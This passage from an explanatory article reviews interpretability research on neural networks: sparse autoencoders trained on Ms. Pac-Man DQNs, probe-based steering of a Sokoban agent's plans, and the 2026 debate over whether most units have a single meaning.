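Here x is the list of the layer's activations, b is a constant list, d_j is the direction of feature j, and f_j is how active that feature is. There are usually more features (n) than units, but only a few features are active on any frame. Researchers can then compute specialisation scores for features instead of units.

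The features an autoencoder finds depend on how many it allows to be active at once. In the example with three situations and two units, an autoencoder that allows only one active feature needs a separate feature for each situation. If it allows two, it can reproduce every frame with one feature for unit A and one for unit B, without a feature for "door opening". A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder has found the features the network uses.

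In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, Coleman DuPlessie trained a sparse autoencoder on a DQN that plays Ms. Pac-Man. The autoencoder had 2,048 features for a layer of 512 units and allowed 50 to be active at a time. About 80 per cent of the features were dead (never active in 1,000 test games).

Many of the live features were interpretable. Feature 55 was active on 1.05 per cent of frames, when the player was moving left along the bottom of the maze, and it encouraged the agent to continue left or turn up. Feature 1410 was active when the player was losing its last life. DuPlessie argues that learning this feature had no benefit during training, because the game ignores the agent's moves at that point. But a DQN is trained to predict future reward, and detecting that no more will come makes its predictions more accurate, so training could still favour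 the feature.

A second study, *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness* (DuPlessie), repeated this for 24 DQNs. Between 70 and 85 per cent of the features were dead, leaving roughly 300 to 600 live ones. In 17 of the 24 cases, the autoencoder had fewer live features than the layer had units.

These results don't support the idea that the layer holds many more features than units, but they don't rule it out, because an autoencoder can also have dead features when its training goes badly. With 50 features active on every frame, the 300 to 600 live features are active on an average of 8 to 17 per cent of frames. DuPlessie considers features that are active on more than about 10 per cent of frames unlikely to be interpretable, but many of the live features were active much less often than the average.

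The agents' average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411 points, and the best agents tended to have a moderate number of live features. A curve relating score to the number of live features explained 33 per cent of the variation in score (p = 0.015), but its shape is uncertain because there were only 24 agents. An agent's score may also affect its number of live features, because DuPlessie counted them in each agent's own games. A weak agent that dies early sees fewer situations, so fewer features can become active. This could explain why some weak agents had few live features, but not why others had many. Testing every network on the same frames would remove this problem.

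Feature 63 was active in two kinds of scene. In one, it encouraged the agent to go up and right towards a power-up in the top right corner. In the other, it encouraged the agent to go right and not left, which may have helped the agent catch a ghost in the upper right. DuPlessie concludes that the autoencoder failed to separate two concepts, and that it didn't lack room to do so, because so many features were dead. But the feature encourages moving right in both cases, so it might represent a single concept like "go right near the top of the maze". Deciding between one concept and two would require more scenes.

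Sparse autoencoders have also disappointed some researchers who study language models. According to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams got different features from the same model, and features that had seemed clear turned out to be much vaguer. The usual summary measures often don't show whether an autoencoder has found features that the model learned in training, so comparing against an untrained network is as important for features as it is for units.

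### Plans in a Sokoban agent

If researchers already have a hypothesis about what a network represents, they can train a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of activations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used probes to test whether a Sokoban agent plans. The agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 grid. A wrong push can make the level unsolvable, so planning should be useful.

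The agent has three recurrent layers, each with 32 channels whose grids match the game's board. For every square, the probes predicted two things about the rest of the game:

- from which direction the agent will next enter the square, if at all
- in which direction the agent will next push a box off the square, if at all

Each question has five possible answers (up, down, left, right and never). Each probe received only the 32 activations at the relevant square, so it needed just 160 weights. The probes predicted the answers far better than probes that received the board itself. The labels refer to future moves, which were hard to predict from the board alone, so the agent's activations must contain information about what it is going to do. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares helped very little.

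Together, the predictions for all squares often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps at the start, the predictions became more accurate during the wait, as one would expect if the agent was improving its plan.

To test whether the agent used these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one. By default, the agent took the short route. They then added a probe's weights for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route:

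new activations = old activations + w

where w is the probe's list of 32 weights for the chosen answer. An intervention counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used random lists of weights with a similar overall size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
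|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The comparison with random weights is necessary because, in five of the six tests, even random weights sent the agent or the box along the long route in more than a quarter of cases, although the results varied widely between random lists. The probe weights did much better, most clearly in the third layer. This is strong evidence that the directions found by the probes affect the agent's behaviour in the expected way.

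These results don't show that the plan requires combinations of channels. A probe could put nearly all of its weight on one channel, and Taufeeque and colleagues found channels in a Sokoban agent that each stand for one direction. Comparing the full probe with the best single channel, on both prediction and intervention, would show how much the other channels add.

### Do most units have one main job?

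In October 2026, researchers began to argue publicly about whether they had given up on single units too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argued that most units that look polysemantic do so only because of weak tools and poor descriptions. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, and had earlier developed the method for editing the CoinRun agent.

His best-known example is a unit in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long used it to illustrate polysemantic units. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Cammarata now thinks it responds to V-shaped contours, which also occur in fox faces and some flames. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the unit also responds to pool tables,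 but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The inactive cases matter because a description broad enough to cover everything the unit responds to might also cover many things that don't activate it.

Cammarata also proposes that units acquire several meanings through recursive generalisation, in which a unit starts with one pattern and gradually extends to related ones. For example, a unit in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Superposition would instead group unrelated things because they rarely occur together.

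Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a large language model. Units in this model can output positive or negative numbers, and each sign is one pole. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In a random sample of 500 units from the older GPT-2 XL, he found that about 70 per cent had one main meaning.

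In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata worked on interpreted only 1.7 per cent of GPT-2 XL's units. That figure counts units for which an AI-written explanation accounted for more than half of the variance in activation. The later figure of 90 per cent comes from a different model and counts units with one main meaning, so the two aren't directly comparable. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, also objects to treating the change as a like-for-like improvement.

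Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but, according to IBTimes UK, "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a unit with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic. Hindustan Times reports a second objection, that researchers may understand part of what a unit does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a unit that recognises pointed objects might contribute to something quite different when another unit is also active.

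The first objection is partly about words. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists five criteria that researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning:

- it responds to a coherent set of inputs
- it reliably detects a particular concept
- a short description covers its behaviour
- it plays one causal role in the computation
- it can't be split into smaller components

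A unit can meet some of these criteria and fail others. The "do it yourself" unit has a short history that connects its meanings, but it doesn't reliably detect any one phrase. Both sides could therefore agree on when the unit is active and still disagree about whether it has a single function.

The second objection is that a unit's strongest activations are incomplete evidence of what it does. Suppose a unit outputs 10 on the 1 per cent of inputs that contain the feature it mainly detects, and 0.5 on another 40 per cent that don't. The main feature adds 0.1 to the unit's average activation, and the weak responses add 0.2. A description based on the strongest activations would be accurate but leave out two thirds of the unit's total output. Whether this matters depends on how later layers use the weak activations.

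In November, Goodfire published a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It reports that units in language models are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. One example is a unit for Colorado that also has a rare "tornado" mode, which again raises the question of what counts as one job. Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors, so it isn't independent confirmation.

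All of this evidence comes from image and language models, not game-playing agents. Cammarata expects larger models to have narrower, more recognisable units, so his argument gives little reason to expect such units in a DQN with 512 units in its last hidden layer. The few results from game-playing agents are mixed. The CoinRun patterns were mostly close to single channels, but the maze agent with several goals used the same channels for all of them.

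### When units specialise to groups of inputs

*Revenge of Monosemanticity*, published in August 2026, uses theory and experiments to study when the units of simple networks specialise to clusters of inputs. Its specialisation score measures the alignment of a unit's weights, not how active the unit is in a situation, and the two can differ considerably.

For example, suppose that one cluster of inputs lies around (4, 0) and another around (0, 4). These three ReLU units could respond to them:

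| Weights | Constant | Activation at (4, 0) | Activation at (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0.9) | −3.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

The first two units have identical weights, perfectly aligned with the first cluster, but the second unit is inactive in both clusters. The third unit's weights point almost equally towards both clusters, but it is active only in the first because its constant sets the threshold between them, so its class selectivity index is 1, the highest possible. A theory that predicts aligned weights therefore doesn't directly predict which units will have high specialisation scores in a recording.

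Some game agents may well receive inputs that fall into clusters. Enduro's day, night and ice look quite different, and the activations that Zahavy and colleagues mapped also formed clusters. But in Pong the ball and paddles move continuously, so "approaching" and "receding" need not form separate clusters of frames. An agent's later layers are fully connected, like the networks in the paper, but their inputs change during training because the earlier layers are still learning and the agent's choices affect which frames it sees. A cluster such as "ball above the bricks" in Breakout may hardly exist until the agent has learned to dig a tunnel, so units could specialise to it only late in training.
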